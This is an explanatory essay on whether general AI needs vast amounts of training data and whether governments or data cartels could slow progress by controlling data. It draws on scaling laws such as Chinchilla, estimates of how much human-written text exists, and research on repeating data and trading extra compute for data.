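# Does general AI need vast amounts of data, and could governance use data to slow it?

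## The argument that general AI needs vast amounts of data

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work that people can do. The closest systems today are large language models, programs that get their abilities from huge collections of text and other data instead of from hand-written rules. In 2026, the developers of two open model families disclosed that they had trained their flagship models on 15 trillion and 33 trillion tokens. A token is about three quarters of an English word.

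Many people conclude from such figures that AGI will need data on at least the same scale. Some of them also conclude that if progress depends on data, a government or an alliance of data owners could slow or steer it by controlling who gets the data. The second conclusion can be wrong even if the first is right, because an input, such as air, can be indispensable without anyone being able to control it.

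### How a model learns from data

A language model is a neural network made of many layers of simple connected units. Adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights, set the strength of the connections, and their count is the usual measure of a model's size. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, gives 1.6 trillion for the larger of its two models. Training sets the parameters. A program feeds the network an example, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and shifts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this for weeks or months. The network learns grammar and chemistry, which nobody writes into it, only because parameters that capture them reduce the error.

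The first and largest stage is pre-training, in which the network has to predict the next token in a stretch of text. The last line of a solved physics problem is much easier to predict with parameters that capture some physics, and such gains add up over trillions of tokens. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which documents six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, credits pre-training with most of a model's knowledge and general language ability, and with most of the computing cost. In the next stage, post-training, developers give the model demonstrations of good answers, or let it attempt tasks while a person or a checking program scores the results, and then train it to strengthen whatever behaviour scored well (reinforcement learning). The data at this stage consists largely of demonstrations, attempts and scores, and developers have to create or buy much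 of it.

Besides data, a developer needs compute and algorithms. Compute is the amount of calculation, counted in arithmetic operations (FLOP). The largest training runs have probably used more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Algorithms include the design of the network and the procedure for adjusting it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) compares data to fuel and compute to an engine.

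Training compute rises with both the number of parameters and the number of tokens, because every token has to pass through the network. A developer that buys more chips will therefore usually want more data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training compute for the largest models is growing about fivefold a year and their datasets about two and a half times. Meanwhile, better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of two to six each year.

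### The argument in four premises

Writers on the subject tend to defend one or two parts of the argument and leave the rest unspoken. Assembled, it runs like this:

1. Capable general-purpose AI has so far needed enormous datasets.
2. AGI will need at least as much data.
3. Data of that kind is scarce.
4. Whoever controls a scarce and necessary input can control the pace or direction of progress.

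If all four hold, control of training data could slow or steer progress towards AGI.

The training sets that developers disclose are strong evidence that AI has needed enormous datasets so far, and so are scaling laws, fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size, data and compute. But an enormous dataset need not contain an enormous amount of human writing. About 10 trillion of the tokens used to train *K2-Horizon* are synthetic, meaning that models or programs produced them. A model trained on more tokens is also not necessarily better. The K2-Horizon flagship, with 375 billion parameters, trained on 15.1 trillion tokens, while its sibling with 7 billion parameters trained on about 22 trillion.

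The argument depends mostly on premise 2, that AGI will need at least as much data, which is an extrapolation. It can be tested against other kinds of learners: children, programs that generate their own practice, robots, and AI systems that help build their successors. There is already some reason not to predict the future from pre-training. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that rules aimed at the scale of pre-training would become less effective as companies turned to models that reason for longer while in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the same shift, with gains since January 2025 coming increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use. These changes affect which data matters but don't remove the need for it.

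Once AI reaches human level, there are no human examples of better performance for it to learn from. *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion*, by the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI would then have to produce better data than any that exists. Forethought expects this to slow self-accelerating AI progress but not to stop it.

Whether suitable data is scarce is disputed, and the main evidence is estimates of how much human text exists. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, spoke of "peak data" at the NeurIPS conference in December 2024 and said that "we have but one internet", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder says AI is reaching "peak data"*. *The Data Crunch* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), similarly argues that the leading laboratories are using up much of the open data within easy reach, and that many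 of the most valuable remaining datasets are proprietary, badly structured or hard to access.

Trask and Strahm, in *Unlocking a Million Times More Data for AI*, reply that the problem is access, because the world has digitised 180 to 200 zettabytes of data, over a million times what the leading models trained on. This reply is weaker than it looks because it counts bytes, and a frame of video takes up more bytes than a paragraph of text but carries less meaning. They do have a point, though, that "scarce" can mean either that the data does not exist or that its holders do not share it.

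Premise 4 turns the argument into a proposal. *OPEC for a slow AGI takeoff*, a post by vyrax on the Effective Altruism Forum from when GPT-4 was a leading model, states it most plainly. It calls for stronger data protection laws, which would let people sue over any link between their data and a model's output, and for a "data cartel" that would make AI companies pay for their training data. More recently, Dagher (2026) makes a narrower proposal in *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, arguing that the US government should bar sales of custom-made training data to Chinese AI developers because high-quality data is the scarcest ingredient. The standard objection, made by Sastry and colleagues, is that data is easy to share and many people can use it at once, whereas advanced chips are physical objects from a handful of suppliers.

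### Three senses of "necessary"

Vast data could be necessary in principle, in the sense that no possible learner could reach general competence with less. A single counterexample would refute a claim that strong, and people are the obvious candidates. Someone who hears and sees 2,000 words an hour takes in roughly 200 million tokens between birth and adulthood, by the estimate in Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*. DeepSeek's larger model trained on 33 trillion, about 165,000 times as many. (Whether evolution and the senses make up the difference is a fair question about people.)

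A weaker claim, which is much easier to defend, is that current methods need vast amounts of data. These methods train neural networks to predict tokens and then have them practise on scored tasks. The claim would no longer hold if new methods could learn from far less data, but nobody knows whether or when such methods will be found.

A still weaker claim is that vast data is necessary only for competing at the frontier at an acceptable cost. A developer might manage with less, but too slowly or too expensively to keep up with rivals. A company pays for training once and spreads the expense over billions of sessions, so it can afford to be "ludicrously inefficient", in the words of the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, and still make money. Developers may use so much data simply because it is profitable, so the size of today's training sets is poor evidence of what they would do without them.

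What a restriction on data could achieve depends on which of these claims is true. An embargo could block AGI altogether only if AGI needs vast amounts of data in principle. If only current methods need that much, an embargo would delay AGI until developers found another method, and *OPEC for a slow AGI takeoff* asks for no more than that. Companies cut off from easy data would have to find "smarter and better ways" to build models, and the search would give safety researchers time. The plan is coherent, but it gives developers a strong reason to do the research that would make the embargo useless. If the need is only commercial, a restriction raises costs for the developers it binds and leaves everyone else free to pull ahead. That is the aim for Dagher, who wants to raise costs for Chinese laboratories in particular, but it is a defect for anyone who wants AI as a whole to slow down.

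### What "humanoid AI" means

The phrase "humanoid AI" often comes up in this debate, and it has two meanings that call for different data. It can mean AI with a human-like mind, with or without a body, or AI that controls a human-shaped robot, even if the robot only does simple tasks such as loading a dishwasher. Controlling a robot requires data about movement, force and contact, and written text contains very little of that. An AI with a human-like mind but no body might never need such data.

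The "mind" meaning is also ambiguous. "Human-like" can describe what a system can do, which it may have learned from any quantity of data, or how it learns. In the second sense, modest data is part of the definition, so a program that needs trillions of tokens does not qualify however well it performs. The Dwarkesh Podcast essay uses this second sense when it starts by defining intelligence as sample efficiency, meaning how little data a learner needs in a field before it can operate there fluently. By that standard, an enormous training set is a sign that something is missing. Definitions of AGI based on the work a system can do set no limit on data, so two people can agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether general intelligence needs vast data.

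### Volume, quality and variety

"Vast amounts of data" suggests trillions of tokens, but data also differs in quality and in the range of subjects and tasks it covers. A model can learn more from a correct proof than from the same number of tokens of spam. It can't learn to audit accounts from poetry, however much poetry it is trained on. A developer can also double the volume of a dataset with near-copies of the same web pages and gain very little.

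Spending on data has shifted towards quality and variety. Dagher describes an industry that builds simulated workplaces where AI agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks, can practise real jobs. For one recent evaluation suite, the data company Mercor assembled 256 professionals, including former bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers, with almost 13 years' experience on average. They spent five to ten days building simulated firms with internal files and working software. The Dwarkesh Podcast essay goes further and argues that most of the recent progress came from wider and better data, with little improvement in how efficiently models learn from it.

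If that is right, AGI might need examples from every trade but not many from each. Premise 2 would then be right about the variety of data needed but wrong about the volume. The essay's own estimate is less optimistic: each new skill takes the work of at least hundreds of human experts.

Bulk text and custom-made data also differ in how easily anyone could withhold them. Large developers already have copies of web text, and some give it away. The release that accompanied *K2-Horizon* put 21.6 terabytes of training data online for anyone to copy. Custom-made data has few producers and few buyers. By one industry count that Dagher cites, four US companies hold more than 75 percent of the market. A rule on custom-made data is more likely to be effective, although it would cover a much smaller part of what models learn from.

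### Bottlenecks and chokepoints

A bottleneck is a shortage that slows progress whether or not anyone wants it to. A chokepoint is an input whose supply someone can control, because developers need it, cannot easily replace it, and get it through few enough parties for a rule to be enforceable. Comparisons with oil have been used to illustrate both ideas, which may be why people confuse them. When Sutskever likened data to fossil fuel, he meant that the supply is finite. *OPEC* uses oil to illustrate control of supply. There was plenty left in the ground in 1973, but the price quadrupled within months because producers withheld it. The post explicitly sets aside whether the internet's text is running out. This is logically sound because a cartel depends on control of supply, which scarcity alone does not provide.

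Data is harder for a cartel to control than oil because training doesn't use up a dataset, and copying one costs almost nothing. *How to Leverage Data as an AI Chokepoint*, an essay on what middle-sized countries could trade for access to frontier models, argues that pre-training is therefore the worst stage at which to bargain. Once a model has trained on a fixed dataset, the knowledge is in its parameters and the owner has nothing left to withhold. Durable leverage requires a continually renewed stream of data and a single institution that controls access to it, a combination the essay finds rare.

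Actual shortages can have both kinds of cause at once. FAI lists both the exhaustion of easily accessible open data and copyright litigation, which has made unlicensed use riskier and led to some of the largest copyright settlements ever. Legislators could worsen or ease the part of the shortage that comes from copyright. They can do much less about the exhaustion of the open web, apart from adding to the supply, and FAI proposes that the US government do this by making its data available to AI developers.

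## Language models and the scaling laws

The most precise evidence of how much data current methods need comes from scaling laws, which are formulas that researchers fit to the results of many smaller training runs and use to predict the loss, a measure of error, of larger ones. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how loss is calculated with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss is the average, over every token in a test text, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

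OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that learning to make such predictions is the main source of intelligence in modern AI, and that most other techniques only harness that intelligence.

### Two laws with different advice

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues published the first influential scaling law in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained transformers, the type of network used in nearly all of today's language models, and varied the number of parameters from under a thousand to 1.5 billion and the dataset from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They also varied the compute and the shape of the network. Shape hardly affected the loss, but the loss fell smoothly as size, data or compute grew, following a power law, in which each doubling of an input cuts the loss by the same percentage. Larger models learned more from each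 token, so the team advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on size. With ten times the compute, a model should be about 5.5 times larger but train on only 1.8 times as many tokens. GPT-3, which OpenAI released later that year, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

Two years later, a team at DeepMind concluded that such models were far too big for their data. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They analysed the results by fixing the size and varying the tokens, by fixing the compute and varying the size, and by fitting a formula to all the runs. They concluded that size and data should grow at the same rate, so that a model twice as large gets twice as many tokens.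 To test this, they trained a model, Chinchilla, with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters (70 billion against 280 billion) and almost five times the data (1.4 trillion tokens against 300 billion), and it did better on most tasks.

Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of the disagreement to the schedule that gradually shrinks the adjustments to a model's parameters during training. The 2020 team had used a schedule of the same length regardless of how many tokens a model would see. This made training on small datasets look worse than it was and skewed the comparison between model size and data. It was partly for this reason that developers spent two years building models with too little data.

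### The Chinchilla formula

The third analysis in the Chinchilla paper produced the formula that most later work uses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model with unlimited data, because nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's finite size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from finite data. The exponents α and β set how fast these two terms shrink as the model and the dataset grow.

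The constants in the original paper were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the training runs from a published chart by reading off the position and colour of each dot, and fitted the formula again. They found that the original team had rounded β too coarsely and that its fitting program had stopped before it reached the best answer. The original constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted the paper's other two analyses and the way the team had trained Chinchilla itself. The refit is:

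L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The scaling law gives the rule of about 20 tokens per parameter. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so a developer with a fixed compute budget can add parameters only by using fewer tokens. A model is compute-optimal when shifting a little compute between the two would no longer lower the loss. Because the law's two exponents are almost equal, the penalties for limited parameters and limited data are almost equal at that point, and the best N and D both grow roughly with the square root of compute.

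The best ratio of tokens to parameters is not always 20, because higher-quality data lowers it, according to work by Bi and colleagues (2024) that Besiroglu and colleagues cite.

### How far size can replace data

The formula lets us calculate how much data a developer could save by building a larger model. Suppose a model has 1 trillion parameters and is trained on 15 trillion tokens, about as many as the K2-Horizon flagship. With the refitted constants, N^0.3478 is about 14,900, so the size penalty is 482.01/14,900, or 0.0323. D^0.3658 is about 66,000, so the data penalty is 2085.43/66,000, or 0.0316. Adding the floor of 1.8172 gives a loss of 1.8811.

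An infinitely large model has no size penalty. It could reach the same loss with a data penalty of 0.0639, the sum of the two, and solving 2085.43/D^0.3658 = 0.0639 gives about 2.2 trillion tokens. That is 6.9 times less data. Models of other sizes would reach the same loss as follows:

| Parameters | Tokens needed | Training compute, relative to the 1-trillion model |
|---|---|---|
| 500 billion | 37 trillion | 1.2 |
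| 1 trillion | 15 trillion | 1 |
| 2.6 trillion | 7.5 trillion | 1.3 |
| 10 trillion | 4.4 trillion | 2.9 |
| 100 trillion | 2.9 trillion | 20 |
| Infinite | 2.2 trillion | Infinite |

A developer that lost half its data could make up for it with a model 2.6 times larger, which would take about 30 percent more training compute and also cost more to run. A developer that lost nine tenths of its data could not make up for it with a model of any size, because the data penalty alone would exceed the original model's total penalty of 0.0639. A larger model can make up for at most about a sevenfold cut in data, and this limit applies to compute-optimal models of any size because their two penalties are always nearly equal. A mild restriction on data would therefore do little more than raise developers' costs, while a severe one would force them to find better data or a different method. Even at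 the limit, the model would need 2.2 trillion tokens, about 11,000 times the 200 million or so that a person takes in by adulthood, so on this formula brain size alone would not explain how people learn from so little.

These estimates extrapolate the fit well beyond the training runs behind it. A trillion parameters is about 60 times the size of the largest model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained for it, and 15 trillion tokens is 30 times their largest dataset. The estimates also depend heavily on the constants. With the original team's unrounded constants, an infinitely large model would cut the data needed by a factor of only 3.9. *Skaling* (2026), which compares the Chinchilla formula with a newer law, found that the Chinchilla formula's errors were three to seven times as large far outside the fitted range as inside it. The newer law, in which size and data interact instead of contributing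 two separate penalties, mostly predicted better. It is safer to conclude that size can replace some data, probably several-fold, than to rely on the figure of 6.9.

### Why developers overtrain

Few developers now follow the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. The 7-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model was trained on more than 3,000 tokens per parameter. Training a model on more data than is compute-optimal for its size is called overtraining. According to *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026), frontier models are up to 100 times overtrained by the Chinchilla standard.

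The Chinchilla rule minimises the compute needed to train a model but leaves out the compute needed to run it. A model half the size takes about half as much compute to run, because each token passes through half as many parameters. In the table, the 500-billion-parameter model takes about 20 percent more compute to train than the model twice its size, but about half as much to run. For a product with many users, the saving easily outweighs the extra training. Reinforcement learning is another reason to prefer a smaller model, because the model has to generate huge numbers of attempts during that stage too.

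The refitted constants would not fit K2-Horizon's own data and design exactly, but they imply that a 32-billion-parameter model could match the 7-billion-parameter model's loss with about 0.6 trillion tokens. That is one thirty-sixth of the data and about an eighth of the training compute. The developers used the extra tokens to get a small model that is cheap to run. If a government or a cartel made data scarce, the obvious response would be to go back to larger models and smaller datasets, and developers of the most overtrained models could cut their data use the most.

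### Whether progress comes from data or algorithms

The Chinchilla formula includes the number of training tokens but not their quality. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that better data has driven much of the improvement usually credited to algorithms. His main example is Qwen3, a Chinese model that performs far better than Meta's older Llama 2 despite having nearly the same architecture and training setup. He attributes the difference almost entirely to larger and more carefully targeted datasets. Millidge acknowledges that he offers no detailed evidence, and proposes training old and new model designs on old and new data, with compute fixed, to see where the gains come from.

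Patel and Han ran an experiment of this kind. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public dataset and a published model recipe (the architecture, the optimiser, which is the procedure that adjusts the parameters, and other settings). The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the datasets from OpenWebText (about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted) to Ultra-FineWeb (a far larger collection filtered with a trained classifier). They then trained models on combinations of recipes and datasets at several budgets up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They couldn't compare the models by loss because the training data differed, so they used OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks. The scores were noisy, so they repeated runs with different random starting points.

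At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of improvements in data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, compared with 3.7 for six years of improvements in model recipes. The two gains were mostly independent, since adding the effects of recipe and dataset explained 88 percent of the variation in scores. A developer could have used the 2025 data with the 2019 recipe and still got most of the benefit.

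The gain from data probably came from its quality. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP is enough to train a model of about 290 million parameters on about 6 billion tokens, which is less text than OpenWebText held in 2019. If the models were near that size, they benefited only from the better selection of text in the later datasets, not from the extra volume. This supports the claim that AI progress depends on data, but it offers little support for controlling data by limiting its quantity, because the improvement came from methods of extracting and filtering public web pages.

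Patel and Han doubt that the result carries over directly to large models. Junk in the training data harms a small model more than a large one, because a small model has little capacity. Strict filtering leaves less text, so a large model would have to train on the same text dozens of times, with worse results. Patel and Han also suspect that their measure misses the main value of work on model design, which was to make very large training runs possible. Larger runs become unstable and run out of memory, and many of the most important inventions dealt with those problems, which barely arise at 10¹⁹ FLOP. The experiment left out synthetic data and everything after pre-training.

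Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling-law paper and is now chief science officer at Anthropic, seems to take the opposite view. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Kaplan still describes compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, and much of it goes to experiments, reinforcement learning and producing synthetic data.

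Outside estimates also show fast gains. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that their method places models and benchmarks on a common scale, so models can be compared even if they have not all been run on the same tests. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three other estimates, all roughly threefold to fourfold a year.

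The disagreement is partly about words. Researchers who make such estimates usually call the whole yearly saving in compute "algorithmic progress", whether it comes from better algorithms or better data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by Anson Ho, the lead author of *A Rosetta Stone*, calls the label "probably a bit of a misnomer" for this reason and attributes most of the gains to data. Kaplan also contrasts algorithms with the compute used in a training run, without saying how much of the algorithmic part is data. If Anthropic's researchers found a better way to filter web pages or generate practice problems, Kaplan could count it as an algorithm and Patel and Han could count it as data.

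Algorithmic improvements are hard to separate from increases in data. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which Ho discusses, traced most of the efficiency gains it measured to two changes: the switch to transformers from LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time, and the Chinchilla rebalancing, which gave each parameter more data. The rebalancing counts as an algorithmic improvement because it saved compute, but a developer could not have adopted it without more text.

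The sizes of the estimates still don't match. The two factors in Patel and Han's experiment multiply to about 44 over six years, or a little under twofold a year, whereas sixfold a year would come to almost 47,000. Some of the difference must come from what the experiment left out, such as synthetic data, private datasets and post-training. Some may come from improvements that grow with scale. Ho reports that transformers were 6.3 times as efficient as LSTMs at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) illustrates how much a small test could miss with a hypothetical design that saves 10 percent of the compute at 10²⁰ FLOP and makes a run four times as efficient at 10²⁵. The estimates of the total are also weak. Those that Ho collected range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, and his best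 guess is tenfold, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to fiftyfold.

Patel and Han have the only controlled comparison, and it favours data by about three to one. But it covers small models and public recipes, while Kaplan is describing frontier models and knows about Anthropic's own runs. Better data has probably been a large part of progress at every scale, but nobody has published an experiment that could show whether it was the larger part at the frontier.

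### What scaling laws can and cannot show

Scaling laws can show how one family of methods responds to more data. Transformers that learn to predict text improve smoothly with more data, but with diminishing returns, and a developer can estimate in advance how much a larger dataset would help. This is good evidence that current methods need a great deal of data to reach low loss.

Pre-training loss is an incomplete measure of capability because it leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 had almost the same loss, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss, 0.876, but scored 137, below o1. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz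 (2026) concludes from the same loss figures that OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning models. The Chinchilla formula would have captured almost none of that progress, and it can't be used to estimate how much data the later stages of training need.

The constants also change when methods change. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that since early 2026, the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's own code has fallen about seven times faster than from 2022 through 2025. A forecast that extended the earlier trend would have been badly wrong within a year. OpenAI has not published how much of the speedup came from larger models, more data or better methods.

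Training runs with existing designs cannot establish a limit on what every possible learner needs, because such a limit would also have to hold for designs that nobody has tried. A researcher who had fitted a scaling law to LSTMs would have overestimated the compute needed to reach a given loss, because transformers later reached the same loss with much less. A future design could likewise need less compute, less data or both. Of the numbers in the Chinchilla formula, only E, the floor on loss, could in principle be a property of the text itself and so apply to every learner. B and β, which determine how much data a model needs, describe transformers that DeepMind trained in a particular way on a particular collection of text.

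## The limited stock of human text and ways to stretch it

Scaling laws predict how much text a model of a given size needs, but not whether that much exists. In the best-known estimate of the supply, *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, 2024) puts the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The paper gives an 80 percent chance that the largest training runs would begin using all of it between 2026 and 2032.

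### How the estimate works

Villalobos and colleagues started from the size of Google's index, roughly 250 billion pages. Based on Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, an average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes. These figures give around 440 trillion tokens. When the team simulated the uncertainty in each number, including the chance that the index is several times larger, their central estimate was 510 trillion, with a 95 percent range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

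They then made two corrections, one downward and one upward. Experiments with filters suggested that only 10 to 40 percent of deduplicated web text could be used without hurting performance. But a model can also train on the same text several times, which the team treated as multiplying the supply by up to five. "300 trillion tokens" therefore probably means something like 100 trillion different tokens, each used about three times, so a developer can't stretch that figure further by repeating the text.

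The 2022 version of the paper was more pessimistic, estimating the stock of high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens and predicting that developers would use it up by 2024. It assumed that good training text was half web pages and half curated text, such as books and scientific papers, which is scarce. The amount of writing in the world barely changed between the two versions, but researchers learned how to use more of it. In 2023, other researchers showed that carefully filtered web pages could work better than curated collections, which raised the estimate fivefold. Evidence that models can train repeatedly on the same text raised it by another factor of two to five.

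The estimate still depends heavily on how strict the filter is. Common Crawl's text from before 2023 comes to 240 trillion tokens. DCLM-Baseline, a strictly filtered dataset, keeps 3.8 trillion of them, according to *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026). Most of those are duplicates, and the deduplicated version used in *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) held only 0.77 trillion. A company could store the whole archive and still not have enough text that meets its own standards. The shortage also differs by language. Chinese makes up just 1.3 percent of web content, according to *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026).

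### Whether the projection has held

The projected window has only just opened, so the forecast can't have failed yet, but recent datasets can show whether it is on course. Villalobos and colleagues started from datasets of about 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and found that sizes had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, the largest would hold almost 60 trillion tokens in 2026. The largest well-documented datasets are smaller. A table by Epoch AI gives 36 trillion tokens for Alibaba's Qwen3 in 2025, and the figure for DeepSeek-V4 in 2026 is 33 trillion. The table also gives 150 trillion for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but this is over four times any other entry and was probably inferred from the compute used.

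The leading American companies don't publish the size of their training sets, so outsiders have to estimate it from compute. Parekh (2026), in *AI: AI Loops 101*, cites a New York Times figure of nearly 10²⁷ operations for training GPT-6 Astra. A run of that size would process about 58 trillion tokens at the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, or about 320 trillion at 600 tokens per parameter, the ratio that Mohri and colleagues take from DeepSeek-V4. OpenAI may therefore have used anywhere from a fifth of the estimated stock to all of it. The high figure is unlikely, because it assumes that reinforcement learning took none of the compute. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ operations, so they would have needed at most 18 trillion tokens at the lower ratio and 100 trillion at the higher one.

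Villalobos and colleagues expected compute-optimal models to use the full stock of human text in 2028, in training runs of about 5 × 10²⁸ operations. GPT-6 Astra used about a fiftieth of that compute. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, Epoch AI's estimate of the trend since 2020, runs will reach 5 × 10²⁸ operations in early 2029, about a year later than the central forecast but well inside the forecast window. Heavy overtraining would bring the date forward, and synthetic text would push it back.

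Developers nevertheless already act as if good text were scarce. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (Jha, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that repeating training data has become standard practice. Developers run out of the best text long before they run out of text altogether.

### Training on the same text more than once

Repetition is the simplest way to stretch a dataset. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023) found that training for up to about four epochs, or full passes through the data, worked nearly as well as training on the same number of fresh tokens. By repeating 4 trillion tokens four times, a developer could train a model almost as good as one trained on 16 trillion fresh tokens with the same compute. Further passes added less and less.

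The limit comes from overfitting. A model that sees a text often enough can reduce its error by memorising the wording, which doesn't help it predict new text. In Jha and colleagues' experiments, after several hundred repetitions the error on the training text was close to zero, but the error on other text had risen.

The study's main finding is that repeating data harms mixture-of-experts models, the design that now dominates large models, more than ordinary dense models, which use every parameter on every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token through a few of many parallel sub-networks, so the model uses only a fraction of its huge number of parameters at a time. Dense models got slightly worse at eight repetitions, while mixture-of-experts models got worse at four and had fallen behind dense models that used the same compute by 32. The damage depended on total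 parameters, probably because the extra ones give a model more room to memorise. The largest model in the study had 8.5 billion parameters, almost 200 times fewer than DeepSeek-V4, so the safe number of repetitions for frontier models could be even lower. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, prevented much of the damage, but no method fully matched fresh data.

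Other recent experiments suggest that four epochs is only a rule of thumb. Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, found that the best number of repetitions changes with model size. On mathematical and scientific text, a model with 520 million parameters did better with eight passes than with sixteen. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) found that repeating only part of a dataset can waste compute, though its largest model had just 344 million parameters.

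Developers repeat some sources more than others. GPT-3's training made 3.4 passes over Wikipedia and less than one over Common Crawl. Jha and colleagues found that repeating academic papers did less harm when fresh web text made up most of the training data.

### Using more compute on the same text

Developers settled on today's training methods when text was plentiful and compute was the constraint. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied how to train models in the opposite situation. They used 200 million tokens of web text, set no limit on compute, and looked for the lowest loss on text the models had not seen.

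With standard settings, extra compute soon stopped helping. Training for too many epochs raised the loss, and so did using too many parameters. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The lowest loss was about 3.75.

The first fix was much stronger weight decay. This setting shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step, so a parameter stays large only if the data keep pushing it up. A pattern that recurs across many documents does that, whereas a quirk of one document mostly doesn't, so weight decay discourages memorisation. The usual value is 0.1. For the largest models the best value was 3.2, about 30 times higher. With this change, larger models were better again, and the loss followed a smooth curve:

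L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

N is the number of parameters in billions. An infinitely large model would therefore reach a loss of 3.43.

The team then trained an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions are averaged. The models differed only in their random starting parameters and the order of the data. Three models of 300 million parameters each beat the estimated limit for a single model of any size. One explanation, which Kim and colleagues take from earlier theoretical work, is that text often contains several clues to the next word. A single model tends to rely on one of them, and separately trained models rely on different ones. Ensembles worked best when each member trained for longer with less weight decay. This made the members overfit more, but averaging evened out their separate mistakes.

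The team measured the benefit of each recipe by how much more text the standard one would need to match it:

| Recipe | Loss | Data saving, estimated limit | Data saving, best models actually trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings, tuned | 3.75 | – | – |
| Strong weight decay | 3.43 | 2.29 times | 2.09 times |
| Strong weight decay and ensembles | 3.17 | 5.17 times | 3.75 times |

The losses for the two improved recipes are also estimated limits. The 5.17 figure is for an infinite ensemble of infinitely large models, and the team estimated it by fitting a curve to the limits of several other curves. The 3.75 figure comes from five models with 1.4 billion parameters each and is much more reliable.

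An ensemble of five models takes five times as much compute to run as a single model, but a developer can avoid most of the extra compute by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of others. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight models generate text, then trained a single model with 300 million parameters on a mixture of that text and the original text. The single model kept 83 percent of the ensemble's advantage.

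The result has been shown only at small scale. The team repeated the experiment with up to 1.6 billion tokens and estimated a data saving of over five times at each size, again by extrapolating to the limit. Based on its fitted curves, the team predicts that the saving will persist with larger datasets. But DeepSeek-V4 trained on about 20,000 times as many tokens as the largest of these tests, and nobody has published a test near that scale. The closest thing to a practical trial used an existing model with 3 billion parameters. After further training on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, an ensemble of eight models slightly outscored a model trained conventionally on 73 billion tokens. About half of the ensemble's improvement over conventional training on the same 4 billion tokens came from better settings and repeating the data, and the rest came from combining the models.

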